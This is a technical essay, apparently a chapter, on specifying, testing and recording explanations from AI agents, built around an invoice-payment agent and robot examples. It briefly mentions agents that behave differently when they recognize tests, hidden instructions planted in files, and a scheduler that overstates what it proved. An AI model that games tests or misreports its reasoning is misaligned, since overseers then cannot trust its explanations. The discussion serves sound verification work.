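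| Level | What the standard requires | What the clerk would get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A line on the bank statement |
| 1 | General information on how the system works | A manual listing the agent's checks |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form | A help page that answers questions about the checks |
| 3 | Answers to "why?" in specific cases | An answer to "Why did you pay Alder Furniture $8,200?" |
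| 4 | Answers to "what if?" | An answer to "Would you have paid if only 30 chairs had arrived?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user | Fuller messages for a new clerk, shorter ones for an experienced one |

The scales for other groups measure different things. The public's scale starts with a rule that a system should identify itself as a machine, so the agent would have to disclose this when it emails a supplier. Certifiers need at least a technical specification and evidence of how the developer tested the system, and at higher levels they may need the source code and the materials to repeat those tests.

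"Level 3 for accounts clerks" is a much better requirement than "explainable", but an agent could still answer every "why?" question with an invented reason. The standard's definition of transparency requires honest information, but Winikoff and colleagues point out that the standard's worked example of a medical diagnosis system leaves out how anyone could know that an explanation gave the actual reason.

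Their own scoresheet fills this gap. It records who has access to the source code, the training data, the developers and people who know the field. It rates the reliability of the explanations as low or high and, more importantly, records what the developer did to make them reliable. It also covers whether people have adequate information on how the system works and how well it works. For explanations of single decisions, it records whether the recipient can ask follow-up questions and whether the explanations indicate both confidence and how far they generalize. It also records which questions the system can answer ("why?", "why not?", "what if?") and whether it answers them automatically or somebody has to piece the answer together.

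Suppose a language model reads the invoices and ordinary code then applies the payment rules. The company can inspect the code but not the model's training data. Explanations of the rules should get a "high" for reliability because they come straight from a log of what the code checked. The model's explanation of why it read a smudged total as $8,200 should get a "low" until somebody tests it. Winikoff and colleagues had the same problem with a taxi-scheduling system that combined a planner with trained networks, and they recommend noting on the sheet which answers apply to which part.

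The scoresheet's creators filled in sheets for six systems. ChatGPT, which they asked for travel recommendations, did surprisingly well on the range of questions it could answer, but they found no information on whether its answers reflected its actual reasons. A buyer who counted only the types of question would have rated it highly. So far only the creators have used the scoresheet, and only to assess existing systems. They propose using it to specify new ones but have not tried this.

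### What explanations cost

Explanations can damage other qualities of a system. In a literature review, Chazette and colleagues catalogued 57 qualities that explainability can affect, for better, worse or both. Several of the negative effects apply to the invoice agent.

Producing an explanation takes computing time and memory, and keeping the necessary logs can slow a system that has to react immediately. A ten-second delay hardly matters when an agent is processing an invoice due in 30 days, but it would make an agent that trades shares too slow to be useful.

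An explanation can create a security risk by showing people how to get around the agent's checks. If the agent tells suppliers that it pays invoices under $500 without a delivery record, a dishonest supplier could bill $499 for goods it never delivered.

Explanations can reveal personal information, for example by citing a clinic's invoice that names the employee it treated. They can also help protect privacy by showing that a system relies on sensitive data it doesn't need. Developers may not want to disclose how their product works.

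**Usability.** Two thousand invoices a month means about 95 messages each working day, and a clerk who gets that many will soon stop reading them. Chazette and Schneider found that people expected explanations both to make software easier to use and to clutter the screen. They concluded that the outcome depends on the design, and thought familiar rules, such as showing only what the user needs and avoiding technical language, would prevent most of the problems people had named.

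Maintenance becomes more expensive too. When the company changes a payment rule, somebody may have to change the code that explains it as well.

The catalogue is a good list of things to check, but it gives only the direction of each effect, not its size. The search behind it also ended in March 2020, before language-model agents. So the company has to measure the effects on its own system.

The company can avoid some conflicts by giving different people different explanations. The clerk sees all the reasons for a payment. A supplier whose invoice is on hold learns that the delivery record is missing, but not which invoices the agent would pay without one. Investigators can see the full log, and the company restricts who else can see it. To avoid flooding the clerk, the company automatically explains only payments above $5,000, which it expects to be about eight a day. It explains the rest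 on request.

### Putting the requirement into words

Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) developed a guideline for this step in *From Quality Properties to Practice*. It lists ten properties of a good requirement: unambiguity, clarity, understandability, verifiability, readability, structuredness, singularity, objectivity, terminological clarity and completeness. They began with 24 properties, based on eight papers selected from 70 and interviews with three developers, who confirmed points from the literature but added no new ones. They dropped three properties that were hard to separate from the others, then had 20 practitioners rate the remaining 21 for usefulness and pick their top and bottom five.

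Several of these properties overlap, since a sentence that is clear, readable and unambiguous will usually be understandable too. The most useful for the finance director are probably verifiability (measurable criteria), completeness (an actor, a trigger, a behavior and an outcome) and singularity (one condition per requirement). Correctness was among the practitioners' favorites, but it is missing because nobody can judge from the text alone whether a requirement matches what people need. A requirement can therefore have all ten properties and still specify the wrong thing.

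The researchers also built a tool in which a language model, GPT-4o-mini, drafts a requirement, scores it on each property and suggests changes. Six practitioners wrote requirements by hand and then with the tool. The average time fell 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Eighteen software developers then compared the two sets and found no significant difference in how well written they were or how much they would help with implementation.

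These results are weak evidence. Everyone wrote by hand first, so some of the saving may come from practice. The 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of more than half to no reduction. Six people are also too few to reveal many problems. A difficulty that affected one engineer in ten would affect none of the six more than half the time. The lack of a significant difference among 18 developers doesn't show that the two sets were equally good, since a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Obaidi and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and present the tool as a way to save time, not to improve quality.

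The tool's failures are more instructive. One of its requirements was for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand. It didn't specify which parts were confusing, when the explanations should appear or how to check them, so it is no more testable than "payments must be explainable". Another required correct quantities of juice in a shopping list, which is a request for a bug fix rather than an explanation.

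Sometimes a fix is the better answer, and the guideline allows for changing a system so that nobody needs the explanation. If suppliers keep asking why the agent is holding invoices that lack an order number, the company could make its upload form reject such invoices. For the clerk, though, the company does want an explanation, and its requirement now looks like this:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
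| Recipient | The accounts clerk on duty |
| Trigger | The agent schedules a supplier payment of more than $5,000 |
| Content | The order, delivery record and bank account the agent relied on, and the condition each one met |
| Time limit | The clerk sees the message within 10 seconds of scheduling and at least 30 minutes before the money leaves |
| Test | In each of 59 randomly drawn cases, the agent makes the original payment again but holds it whenever testers make one of the named facts fail its condition |

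A message might read: "Paying Alder Furniture $8,200. Order 4417 allows up to $8,200. The warehouse received all 40 chairs. The bank account matches our records." To follow the singularity rule, the developer would number the content, timing and test separately, so that a late but truthful message would fail only the timing requirement.

### A test the agent can fail

A common way to test explanations is to ask people whether they like them. Bersani and colleagues define an explainability requirement as a quality score that has to reach a threshold. In one of their examples, a nurse rates a hospital robot's explanations from 1 to 5, and the explanations pass if the average is above 4. The definition is sound, but high ratings are not evidence that the explanations are faithful. Their other example measures how much several explanations of the same case vary. This would reveal an unstable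 method, but not one that gives the same wrong explanation every time.

Winikoff and colleagues suggest a better test, similar to the one McCluskey wanted, in which testers vary the stated reasons and see whether the behavior changes. For the invoice agent, testers use a copy of the system that is disconnected from the bank. They first run the Alder Furniture invoice again unchanged, and the agent should pay it. Then they run three altered versions, one with the warehouse record changed from 40 chairs to none, one with a lower amount on the order, and one with a different bank account on file. The agent should hold the payment each time. If it still pays when no chairs have arrived, the delivery record was not a condition of the payment, and the message misled the clerk.

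Testers need the unchanged run because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Without that run, an agent that held payments at random might appear to respond to the altered record. Testers also have to change every copy of a fact. If an email in the file still mentions 40 chairs, the agent may hold the payment because the documents disagree rather than because the chairs are missing.

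Some faithful explanations would fail this test. For example, the agent may have paid an invoice because of the warehouse record but would have accepted a signed delivery note instead, so removing the record does not change its decision. The company can either forbid such substitutes or require the message to mention them. Similarly, if an invoice is held because the goods are missing and the bank account is wrong, correcting only one problem will not release the money, so testers have to correct all the stated reasons together.

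An explanation can also be true and pass the test but still be useless. For example, the agent would not have paid if the bank's website had been down, but knowing that doesn't help the clerk. The requirement therefore lists the facts that the message must contain.

The test reveals false reasons but not missing ones. Winikoff and colleagues suggest finding missing reasons by looking for two cases in which the system behaves differently although its explanation refers only to features that the cases share. Suppose the agent pays Alder Furniture but withholds payment on a matching invoice from another supplier, with no problems in the order, delivery or bank account. Something the message left out must have made the difference, perhaps the supplier's name or a hidden instruction in one of the files.

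Neither test shows that the clerk understands the message. Chazette and colleagues suggest testing understanding by comparing how the user thinks the system works with how it actually works, and by measuring how long people take to act on an explanation. Testing whether they then make better decisions requires separate experiments.

### Why 59 cases

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the agent's explanations would fail the test. The chance that *n* randomly drawn cases all pass is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the failure rate is 5% and the testers try 59 cases, this gives

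0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

An agent that fails at least 5% of the time has less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 59 cases. This is what it means for a clean result to support a failure rate below 5% at 95% confidence. With 58 cases, an agent that fails 5% of the time would have a 5.1% chance of passing them all, which is slightly too high. A clean result does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 5%, because that probability also depends on how reliable the agent seemed before the test.

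A 5% limit is not very strict. The company makes about 170 payments above $5,000 each month, so the limit would allow eight or nine misleading messages a month. To support a rate below 1%, the company would need 299 cases without a failure, and for 0.1% it would need 2,995. It could also plan to tolerate one failure, but would then need 93 cases to support the 5% limit. It would have to choose that plan before testing, and can't add 34 cases after seeing one of the first 59 fail.

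The calculation also assumes that the testers draw the cases at random from the kind of payments the agent will handle. If the developer picks them, or they all come from one quiet week in August, the result may not apply to the end of the year. The cases also have to be independent, because 59 copies of one supplier's standard invoice provide little more evidence than one copy.

The agent must also stay the same, because the old result no longer counts if the developer switches to a new language model or rewrites the agent's instructions. No number of test cases would correct for an agent that recognizes tests and behaves differently in them.

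Repeated attempts weaken the result too. If a developer submits 20 versions that each fail on 5% of cases, and the testers draw new cases for each version, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The contract should limit the number of attempts or require more cases after each failure. Testers should also keep the cases secret, because a developer who has seen the 59 cases can fix only those.

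Finally, fraudsters look for the rare kind of invoice that the agent gets wrong, and a random sample may not include one. The company should also have people try to trick the agent with forged orders, altered bank details and hidden instructions. Passing this test is evidence that the agent can cope with those tricks, but the company can't use the result to estimate a failure rate, because nobody can draw a random sample of the tricks that fraudsters will try next.

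## Recording decisions and explaining them from explicit goals and plans

Suppose an auditor asks in November why the invoice agent paid Alder Furniture $8,200 in March. Since then the company has changed two payment rules, the developer has switched the agent to a newer language model, and somebody at the warehouse has corrected the delivery record. Running the invoice through today's agent would show what it does now, which may have little to do with what happened in March. The auditor needs a record from the time of the payment, with roughly these entries:

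| Entry | For the Alder Furniture payment |
|---|---|
| Time | When the agent scheduled the payment |
| Versions | The agent's code, its instructions, the payment rules and the language model |
| Inputs | The invoice, the order, the delivery record and the bank details, as they stood at that moment |
| State | The facts the agent had stored, such as "40 chairs received" |
| Options | Pay or hold for review, and how the agent rated each |
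| Action | The instruction it sent to the bank |
| Result | The bank's reply |

Developers can easily forget to record the options the agent rejected, because the program no longer needs them once it has picked an action. Without that record, the auditor can't tell whether the agent considered holding the payment.

### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that robots and other autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. In an article for the German research institute bidt, Jirotka noted that social robots were already interacting with people, but there was no established process for investigating robot accidents. The word "ethical" expresses the view that deploying such robots without a recorder would be irresponsible.

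Flight recorders date from 1958, and modern ones log more than 1,000 parameters. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues drafted an open standard for a much simpler recorder for social robots in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). Their project had already built and tested model recorders for two robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

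The recorder stores one entry that identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, and another that gives the number of records and the times of the oldest and newest. The rest describe the robot's operation. They can include sensor readings, motor commands, the actual positions of the wheels, camera images, sound clips, the user's commands, and the robot's replies and decisions. In the draft's example, the recorder saves motor and sensor values every two seconds, a camera image every ten seconds, and commands whenever they arrive. When the recorder is full, it overwrites the oldest entry. At one entry every two seconds, a recorder with room for 1,800 entries would keep only the last hour, so somebody would have to secure it soon after an accident.

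A sample entry comes from a wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors. The sixth sensor reads 0.23, the seventh reads 0.15, and the rest read 0.05. The entry also contains a code for turning left and the reason, "obstacle detected". An investigator can check that reason against the sensor values and see that two neighboring sensors had picked something up.

Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect how the robot operates. Winfield and colleagues also want robots to use the recorded data to answer the question "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge that this would break the one-way rule, because the robot would have to read its own recorder. A separate program that reads a copy of the data could avoid the problem.

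The draft's main weakness is how little it requires. Each operational entry must have the time and a checksum, but the sensor values, the decision and the reason for it are optional. The robot's version number is also optional. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that a record of a robot's ethical reasoning would let investigators discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. That is plausible if the reasoning is an explicit program and the recorder copies the reason from it. But a manufacturer could leave the reason blank, or record "obstacle detected" for every left turn, and still comply with the draft.

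The checksum, a number computed from the entry, reveals accidental damage. It offers little protection against tampering, because the draft doesn't call for a cryptographic one, and anyone who changes an entry can compute a matching checksum. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for language-model agents, warns that without cryptographic protection, a forged log looks just like a genuine one.

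### What a language-model agent's record must add

Language-model agents are in some ways harder to record than a robot with eight sensors, because they work mostly with text and other people's software. *NovaFabric* notes that the agent assembles its prompts from stored pieces, the provider can change the model without notice, tools alter real systems, and the agent may start other agents on other machines. The recorder should therefore capture the network traffic itself, which can include more than the agent's own software logs. It should also save the model's replies, since the same prompt may produce a different reply later.

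For the invoice agent, the record should include the full text of each prompt and the request, result and any errors for each **tool call**. It should also include **memory**, meaning notes that the agent saves during one job and reads during another. If the agent noted in January that Alder Furniture always delivers on time and read that note in March, the note may have influenced the payment. The record should also include **messages exchanged with other agents**, because the invoice agent may have relied on a purchasing agent's claim that a manager had approved the order.

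Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, propose a standard bundle of such evidence, which they call a *minimal explanation packet*. A typical packet contains:

- a short summary of the plan, with the main decision points and the rejected alternatives;
- references to the documents the agent retrieved;
- the inputs, outputs and errors of each tool call;
- any safety rules that the run triggered and any signs of unequal treatment between groups of people;
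- cryptographic signatures and timestamps;
- an estimate of the energy and computing the run used.

The survey's sample packet comes from an agent that answered a question about an image. It lists a call to an image-analysis tool, a document search, and a web search tool as a rejected option. It also includes hashes, short codes computed from files. Changing a file changes its hash, so an auditor can check whether a document is the one the agent saw. But nobody can recover a deleted document from its hash, so the company has to keep the document too. The sample has no entry for the model's version or what the agent read from memory, although the survey elsewhere calls for records of memory access. The invoice agent's packet would need both.

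The packet Chaduvula and colleagues describe contains an explanation, the evidence behind it, and checks on its reliability. For an agent that books flights, the explanation links each reasoning step to an action. The evidence includes the customer's request, the tools' outputs and the changes to the agent's memory. The checks, which an ordinary log usually lacks, flag faults such as losing track of a booking and test whether replaying the run gives consistent results.

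Raza and colleagues would also use the packet to stop bad decisions. Before a decision takes effect, a program checks the signatures and hashes, measures how closely the agent's logged actions match its plan, and looks for unequal treatment. If a check fails, the program alerts a person and reverses what the agent has done. For the invoice agent, these checks have to come before the payment, which may be irreversible. The survey doesn't set passing scores or test the packet in practice, so it provides no evidence that the packet helps investigators find causes faster.

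When several agents share a job, each can produce its own packet, with links showing what it passed to the others. An investigator could then trace the claim about the manager's approval back to the purchasing agent and look for the evidence there. The packets will contain bank details and personal information, so companies need to restrict access to them and decide when to delete them, within any legal limits on keeping logs.

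### What a record cannot tell by itself

People can watch everything an agent does and still not know why. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants saw an agent's work broken into steps, with an explanation next to each. They said this made the work easier to check, but they often found the explanations insufficient. One participant noted that the agent had several options and did not explain why it chose one over the others.

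Turning a long log into a reliable account of what happened is also hard. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for agents that answer questions using tools such as web search. The method splits the user's question into requirements, such as finding the author of a book and then the author's year of birth. At each step, it checks the agent's behavior against the evidence in the log. If the agent treats the year as settled although nothing in the log supports it, the method labels the step "ungrounded". If a search has returned the year but the agent acts as though it were still missing, the label is "missed external evidence". A language model then writes an explanation from the labeled steps instead of the raw log.

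Vineis and colleagues compared this method with asking the same language model directly to explain the log. Human raters judged 46% of the 26 directly prompted explanations unfaithful to the log, but none of the 32 produced by the full method. The test covered only 12 questions. It also used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, and a stronger one might do better without the extra steps. Still, the result is a good reason not to trust a language model's summary of a log without checking it.

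"Faithful" here means only that the explanation matches the log. The log may show that the agent stopped searching too early, but not what in the language model made it stop. If the log includes the model's written reasoning, that reasoning may not be the real cause. The method also can't explain anything missing from the log.

The order of events also does not establish what caused what. That requires a test like the one with 59 payments, which testers can run on an old payment only if somebody saved the original inputs and software.

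Some questions are about more than one run. *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers*, by Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, considers lawsuits where a court must decide whether the manufacturer or the user is liable for an accident. The court may need to know how often other systems of the same kind fail, whether the manufacturer tested the system for that environment, and what it told the user about when to intervene. A court can also sometimes assign liability without knowing in detail what the system did. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues likewise treat the ethical black box as one source of data for a wider investigation.

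### How a rover explains a detour

Buiten and colleagues cite research in which engineers wanted to know what a system believed and what it was trying to do. A belief-desire-intention agent stores both explicitly. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing.

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell propose building robots for places such as nuclear sites around an agent of this kind in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (written in 2022, posted in 2026). They have not built the architecture, so the examples below describe how it is meant to work.

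Their main example is a wheeled rover that patrols a store of low-level radioactive waste in steel drums. It has to take radiation readings at a series of waypoints, keep a certain distance from the drums and avoid high-radiation areas if it can. All the rover's information goes to a Central Executive, which consists of the agent, which makes the decisions, and an Explainer, which answers questions about them. Other components can communicate directly to avoid delays, but the Central Executive must receive the same information at the same time.

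One day the rover goes to Waypoint C instead of Waypoint B:

1. The rover is driving from Waypoint A to Waypoint B when its sensors detect something ahead.
2. Software processes the sensor data, and the agent turns the result into a belief that there is an obstacle on the way to B.
3. The agent chooses among plans that people wrote before the mission. Because the rover must not hit obstacles, the new belief makes the agent abandon the trip to B and go to C.
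4. The Explainer stores the sensor data, the belief, the new plan and what triggered it.
5. An operator asks, "Why did you go to Waypoint C instead of Waypoint B?" The Explainer traces the stored events back from the change of plan to the belief, and from the belief to the sensor data.

The answer is that the sensors indicated an obstacle between A and B, and the rover isn't supposed to collide with obstacles. The Explainer could also show an image of the supposed obstacle for the operator to check.

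This explanation has an advantage over one that a language model writes afterward, because the belief in it is the same entry that changed the plan. Engineers can check this by removing the belief in a simulation. The rover should then continue to B if nothing else is in the way.

### Answering "why can't you go there?"

A nuclear inspector may want to know whether the rover would break a safety rule in a situation it hasn't yet faced. The inspector can't learn this from a log of past events, so Luckcuck and colleagues add a *dry run*, in which the agent evaluates an instruction without carrying it out.

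In their example, the inspector asks, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The Explainer finds the plan for going there and has the agent evaluate it. The plan fails because X is closer to a drum on the map than the rules allow, and the Explainer reports this as the reason. Developers would spend most of their effort changing the agent so that the Explainer can trigger its reasoning and identify the condition that blocked the plan. They would also have to make sure that evaluating a plan for an explanation never moves the rover.

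A dry run is a useful safety test because people can do it in simulation before connecting the agent to a robot. But each dry run tests only one instruction under one set of beliefs. The agent might refuse to go to X today but agree tomorrow because a map error has changed the drum's recorded position.

Engineers can cover many more cases with a *program model checker*, which examines every possible run of the agent's program within a model of its surroundings. A checker already exists for agents written in Gwendolen, one suitable language. It could prove, for instance, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. But that belief could be false, as with a rover that has a faulty position sensor and is stuck against a wall.

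The dry run also shows that the Explainer can't be an ethical black box, because it has to make the agent do some reasoning, and Winfield and colleagues want a recorder that never affects the robot. A robot could have both, which would give investigators a record that the Explainer could not disturb.

### Which explanations people preferred

The rover's detour has more than one true explanation. It went to C because its goal is to continue taking readings, and also because its belief that there was an obstacle on the way to B triggered the plan.

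Luckcuck and colleagues summarize two small user studies of which explanations people prefer. Broekens and colleagues tested explanations from belief-desire-intention agents with 30 participants, and Stange and Kopp tested a social robot's explanations of its own behavior with 38. In both studies, people often preferred causal explanations that mentioned the goal of the behavior. But Broekens and colleagues found that for some behaviors it helped to mention the condition that made the action possible.

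These results are only a rough guide. Stange and Kopp suggested that their participants may have preferred the causal explanations because they were longer and more detailed than the others. Both teams also consulted users only after building their systems, whereas Luckcuck and colleagues think users should help design the explanations.

The explanation people prefer may also depend on what they want to know. Visiting B would have served the rover's goal as well as visiting C, so the goal can't explain why the rover chose between them as it did. An operator who asks about that choice needs to hear about the obstacle. A visitor who wonders why the rover is in the building probably wants to hear about the radiation readings.

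### Comparing the agent's plan with another one

Sometimes an alternative was possible, but the agent rated it lower. An agent that searches for the plan it rates highest can explain such a choice by showing how its plan differs from one that includes the alternative. To produce the second plan, the user names the alternative, a program adds it to the problem as a constraint, and the planner searches again.

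Suppose the rover has to visit two waypoints and return to its dock. Its planner charges one point per minute and ten points for crossing a high-radiation area. It picks a route through the north aisle, and the operator asks why it didn't take the middle aisle. There are two ways to construct the alternative:

| Plan | Minutes | High-radiation areas crossed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| North aisle, C then B (chosen) | 14 | 0 | 14 |
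| Middle aisle, C then B | 12 | 1 | 22 |
| Middle aisle, B then C | 8 | 1 | 18 |

The planner must be able to change everything except the operator's choice. If it kept the original order of the waypoints, the middle aisle would seem eight points worse than the chosen route, but with the better order it is only four points worse. The rover can then answer, "The middle aisle would save six minutes but take me through a high-radiation area."

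The operator can disagree with this. If the penalty for crossing the area should be only five points, the middle aisle would total 13 and the rover should have taken it. From the comparison, the operator can see the judgment somebody made when setting the penalties and ask that person to reconsider it.

In general, if c(P) is the cost of the agent's plan and c(Q) is the cost of the best plan that includes the user's alternative, the program looks at

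Δ = c(Q) − c(P)

If Δ is positive, the alternative's extra cost explains the choice. If it is zero, the program should tell the user that the choice was arbitrary. If it is negative, the user has found a better plan, which can happen when the planner stopped before finding the best one. If no plan includes the alternative, the program has to find out which rule makes it impossible, much as in a dry run.

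The nurse-scheduling program of Merhout and Inclezan works this way, using penalties for broken rules as the costs. When a user asks why Zelda has Saturday, February 3, off, the program answers that a schedule without that day off would incur a three-point penalty for breaking the rule that her days off should start on a Saturday.

The program can go wrong, for example, when a user asks why a nurse named Howard isn't on the day shift on February 8. Howard has no stated preferences, so the program has to search through everyone else's to see whether he would fit. The search can't finish in a reasonable time, so Merhout and Inclezan make the program stop after five seconds without a new schedule and use the latest one it found. In that schedule, another nurse, Yanni, has to work a night shift although she prefers the day shift. The program then tells the user that "all possible schedules would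 violate policies" and notes that other schedules might violate different policies.

The program hasn't shown this. Because it stopped early, it can't rule out a schedule that puts Howard on the day shift and breaks no rules. It has established only that c(Q) is at most three points. A more accurate answer would be, "The best schedule I found in the time available would put Yanni on the night shift."

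Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine said each explanation made sense without rereading. Three wanted more information about Zelda's schedule and five wanted more about Howard's, including one who thought the program should give all its reasons instead of adding a note. The survey measured whether participants found the explanations clear, and participants could hardly have noticed from the text that the search was incomplete.

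Contrastive explanations also depend on good records. If someone asks in April about the February schedule, the program needs February's rules, staff and preferences to make a fair comparison. The comparison shows how the alternative scores, but that isn't always why the agent didn't choose it. If the planner stopped early, the true explanation may be that it found another plan first and never considered the alternative.

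### Where explicit plans run out

People have to write the rover's plans before the mission, so they must anticipate what might happen in the waste store. That is feasible in a building where the drums rarely move, but it would be much harder for an agent that handles any request its user types. If no plan fits, the Explainer can report only that the agent had none. Luckcuck and colleagues think their approach should also work for agents that learn new plans, provided the Explainer can access them, but a learned plan helps only if people can read it.

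Even a good plan doesn't contain the reasons behind its rules. The rover can report that Waypoint X is too close to a drum, but not why the minimum distance is two meters instead of one. An inspector would need the safety analysis to find out, so it makes sense for each rule to include a reference to the document that justifies it.

A more serious problem is that beliefs often come from trained networks. Luckcuck and colleagues use explicit reasoning for high-level decisions and restrict machine learning to narrower jobs, such as recognizing objects in camera images. If the network mistakes a strip of reflective tape for an obstacle, the rover forms a false belief and takes a detour. The Explainer will correctly report that the rover turned because it believed there was an obstacle. The operator may spot the tape in the attached image, but the agent's beliefs and plans won't explain why the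 network misidentified it.

The invoice agent has the same problem when its language model misreads a smudged total. The log can show that the code then followed every payment rule, but engineers have to study the model to find out why it misread the number.

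## Explaining trained networks from outside and inside

When the rover mistakes reflective tape for an obstacle, or the invoice agent misreads a smudged total, the error occurs inside a trained network, which has no readable list of beliefs. Engineers can study the network from outside, by comparing its inputs with its outputs, or from inside, by examining the numbers it computes along the way. Both approaches have produced convincing but false explanations, so developers using either one also need a way to detect such errors.

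### Splitting a reward into separate aims

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring more of a numerical reward. Many such agents learn a value for each available action, written Q(s, a), which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then continues as usual. The agent picks the action with the highest value. That comparison is the only explanation available for the choice, and it doesn't show why one action was expected to bring more reward than another.

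Designers usually build the reward by adding up several things they care about. *Reward decomposition* keeps these apart during training. If C is the set of aims, then

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a) and Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summing over each aim c in C

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes agents that learn a separate value for each aim, often using one network with shared lower layers.

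Take a hospital robot that has learned to deliver medical kits. Its designers rewarded fast deliveries and subtracted points for getting in people's way, using battery power and making noise near patients. At a junction, the robot can take the main corridor or a longer service corridor:

| Aim | Main corridor | Service corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery | 20 | 14 | −6 |
| Keeping clear of people | −11 | −2 | +9 |
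| Saving battery | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| Quiet near patients | −3 | −1 | +2 |
| Total | 4 | 7 | +3 |

The last column shows why the robot takes the service corridor. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this comparison a *reward difference explanation*. A busy nurse needs less than four numbers, so the robot can instead give a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which lists the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. The service corridor loses a total of eight points on speed and battery but gains nine for keeping clear of people, so the robot doesn't need to mention noise. It can answer, "This way is slower and uses more battery, but I'm less likely to get in somebody's way."

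The parts add up correctly only if each one is calculated as though the robot will keep choosing actions by their total. If the battery value were calculated as though the robot would save as much power as possible from the next junction on, the table would mix predictions about different journeys.

A big advantage of these explanations is that they use the same numbers the robot compares when it chooses. Testers can confirm this by deleting the points for keeping clear of people. The main corridor then scores higher, 15 to 9, so the robot should switch to it.

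The numbers are predictions and can still be wrong. If the robot trained in a simulation with unusually crowded corridors, the −11 will exaggerate the risk. The table also doesn't show what in the camera image led to the −11. And this breakdown would not be possible if the robot had learned from people who gave each delivery a single overall rating.

*A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) notes that most early evidence for the method came from toy examples and Atari games, and applies the method to a grasping robot arm and a flying agent that has to land. In a simulated highway, *Integrating Policy Summaries* found that agents learned about as well with a split reward as without one.

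### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Engineers who inherit a finished policy can try to copy it into a readable model. This is a form of imitation learning, which *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) lists among the ways to explain policies that people can't interpret directly. The engineers run the hospital robot through thousands of situations, record what it perceived and did, and fit a decision tree to the records. The resulting tree might be: "If there are more than four people in the main corridor, take the service corridor. Otherwise take the main corridor, unless it is night and the kit isn't urgent."

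Suppose this tree agrees with the network on 97% of decisions. That sounds high, but if a delivery involves 100 decisions and the disagreements are independent, the chance that the tree matches the robot for a whole trip is

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

or about one in twenty. A single disagreement can also take the tree somewhere the robot would never have gone, where the records offer no guidance. Engineers can reduce this problem by letting the tree drive a simulated robot, asking the original network what it would do in each new situation, and adding the answers to the records.

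The 3% of cases that the tree fails to match may matter most. A tree fitted to ordinary days is unlikely to include a branch for fire alarms, and an investigator may well be asking about what happened during one. Adding branches improves the match, but a tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 endpoints, and hardly anyone would read it.

Even if the tree matches the network on every recorded case, the two may depend on different inputs. If the corridor is always crowded during visiting hours, the tree may test the time of day while the network responds to people. The explanation would then fail when visiting hours were quiet. The tree also needs named inputs. Testing for "more than four people" requires software that counts people, and a tree that tested individual camera pixels would be no more readable than the network.

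The hospital could control the robot with the decision tree instead of the network. The tree would then be the robot's actual program, so nobody would need to ask whether it explained the network faithfully. The robot would lose any performance that the tree failed to copy, but for a job as simple as choosing corridors, the tree may well be the better choice.

### Heat maps and the stories people tell about them

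A heat map highlights the parts of an input that most influenced the output. For an agent that plays a video game, one common method is to blur a small patch of the screen, measure how much the network's preferences among actions change, and repeat this across the whole screen. People then infer from the bright patches what the agent was doing.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers used saliency maps. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of the claims proposed a hypothesis about what the agent had learned, but only three of the 46 came with more direct experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

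They then tested three such stories themselves, using versions of two Atari games in which they could rearrange the objects and still get a realistic screen. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A popular story is that trained agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it, and the heat map lit up around the tunnel. If the agent was aiming at tunnels, the bright patch should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved it. Instead, the patch faded when they shifted the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks didn't restore the pattern.

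In saliency maps of Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, randomized it or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, typically because it died early, but the score's brightness changed over time in almost the same way in each case. The score evidently mattered, but the maps gave little indication of how. Enemies close to the player also seemed brighter than distant ones, but measurements showed at most a very weak relation between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect.

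This evidence covers two games and one type of agent, and it counts more against the explanations people drew from the heat maps than against the maps themselves. An agent that had learned to aim only at tunnels on the right might well produce the Breakout maps. That explanation differs from the popular one, and nobody could have told them apart without moving the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues recommend using heat maps to explore hypotheses, which someone then has to test.

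A heat map for the invoice agent might likewise highlight the bank account number on the Alder Furniture invoice because the agent compared it with the account on file, or because the agent copied it into the payment. The clerk needs to know which, and testers can find out by changing the account on file.

### Finding a concept inside a language model

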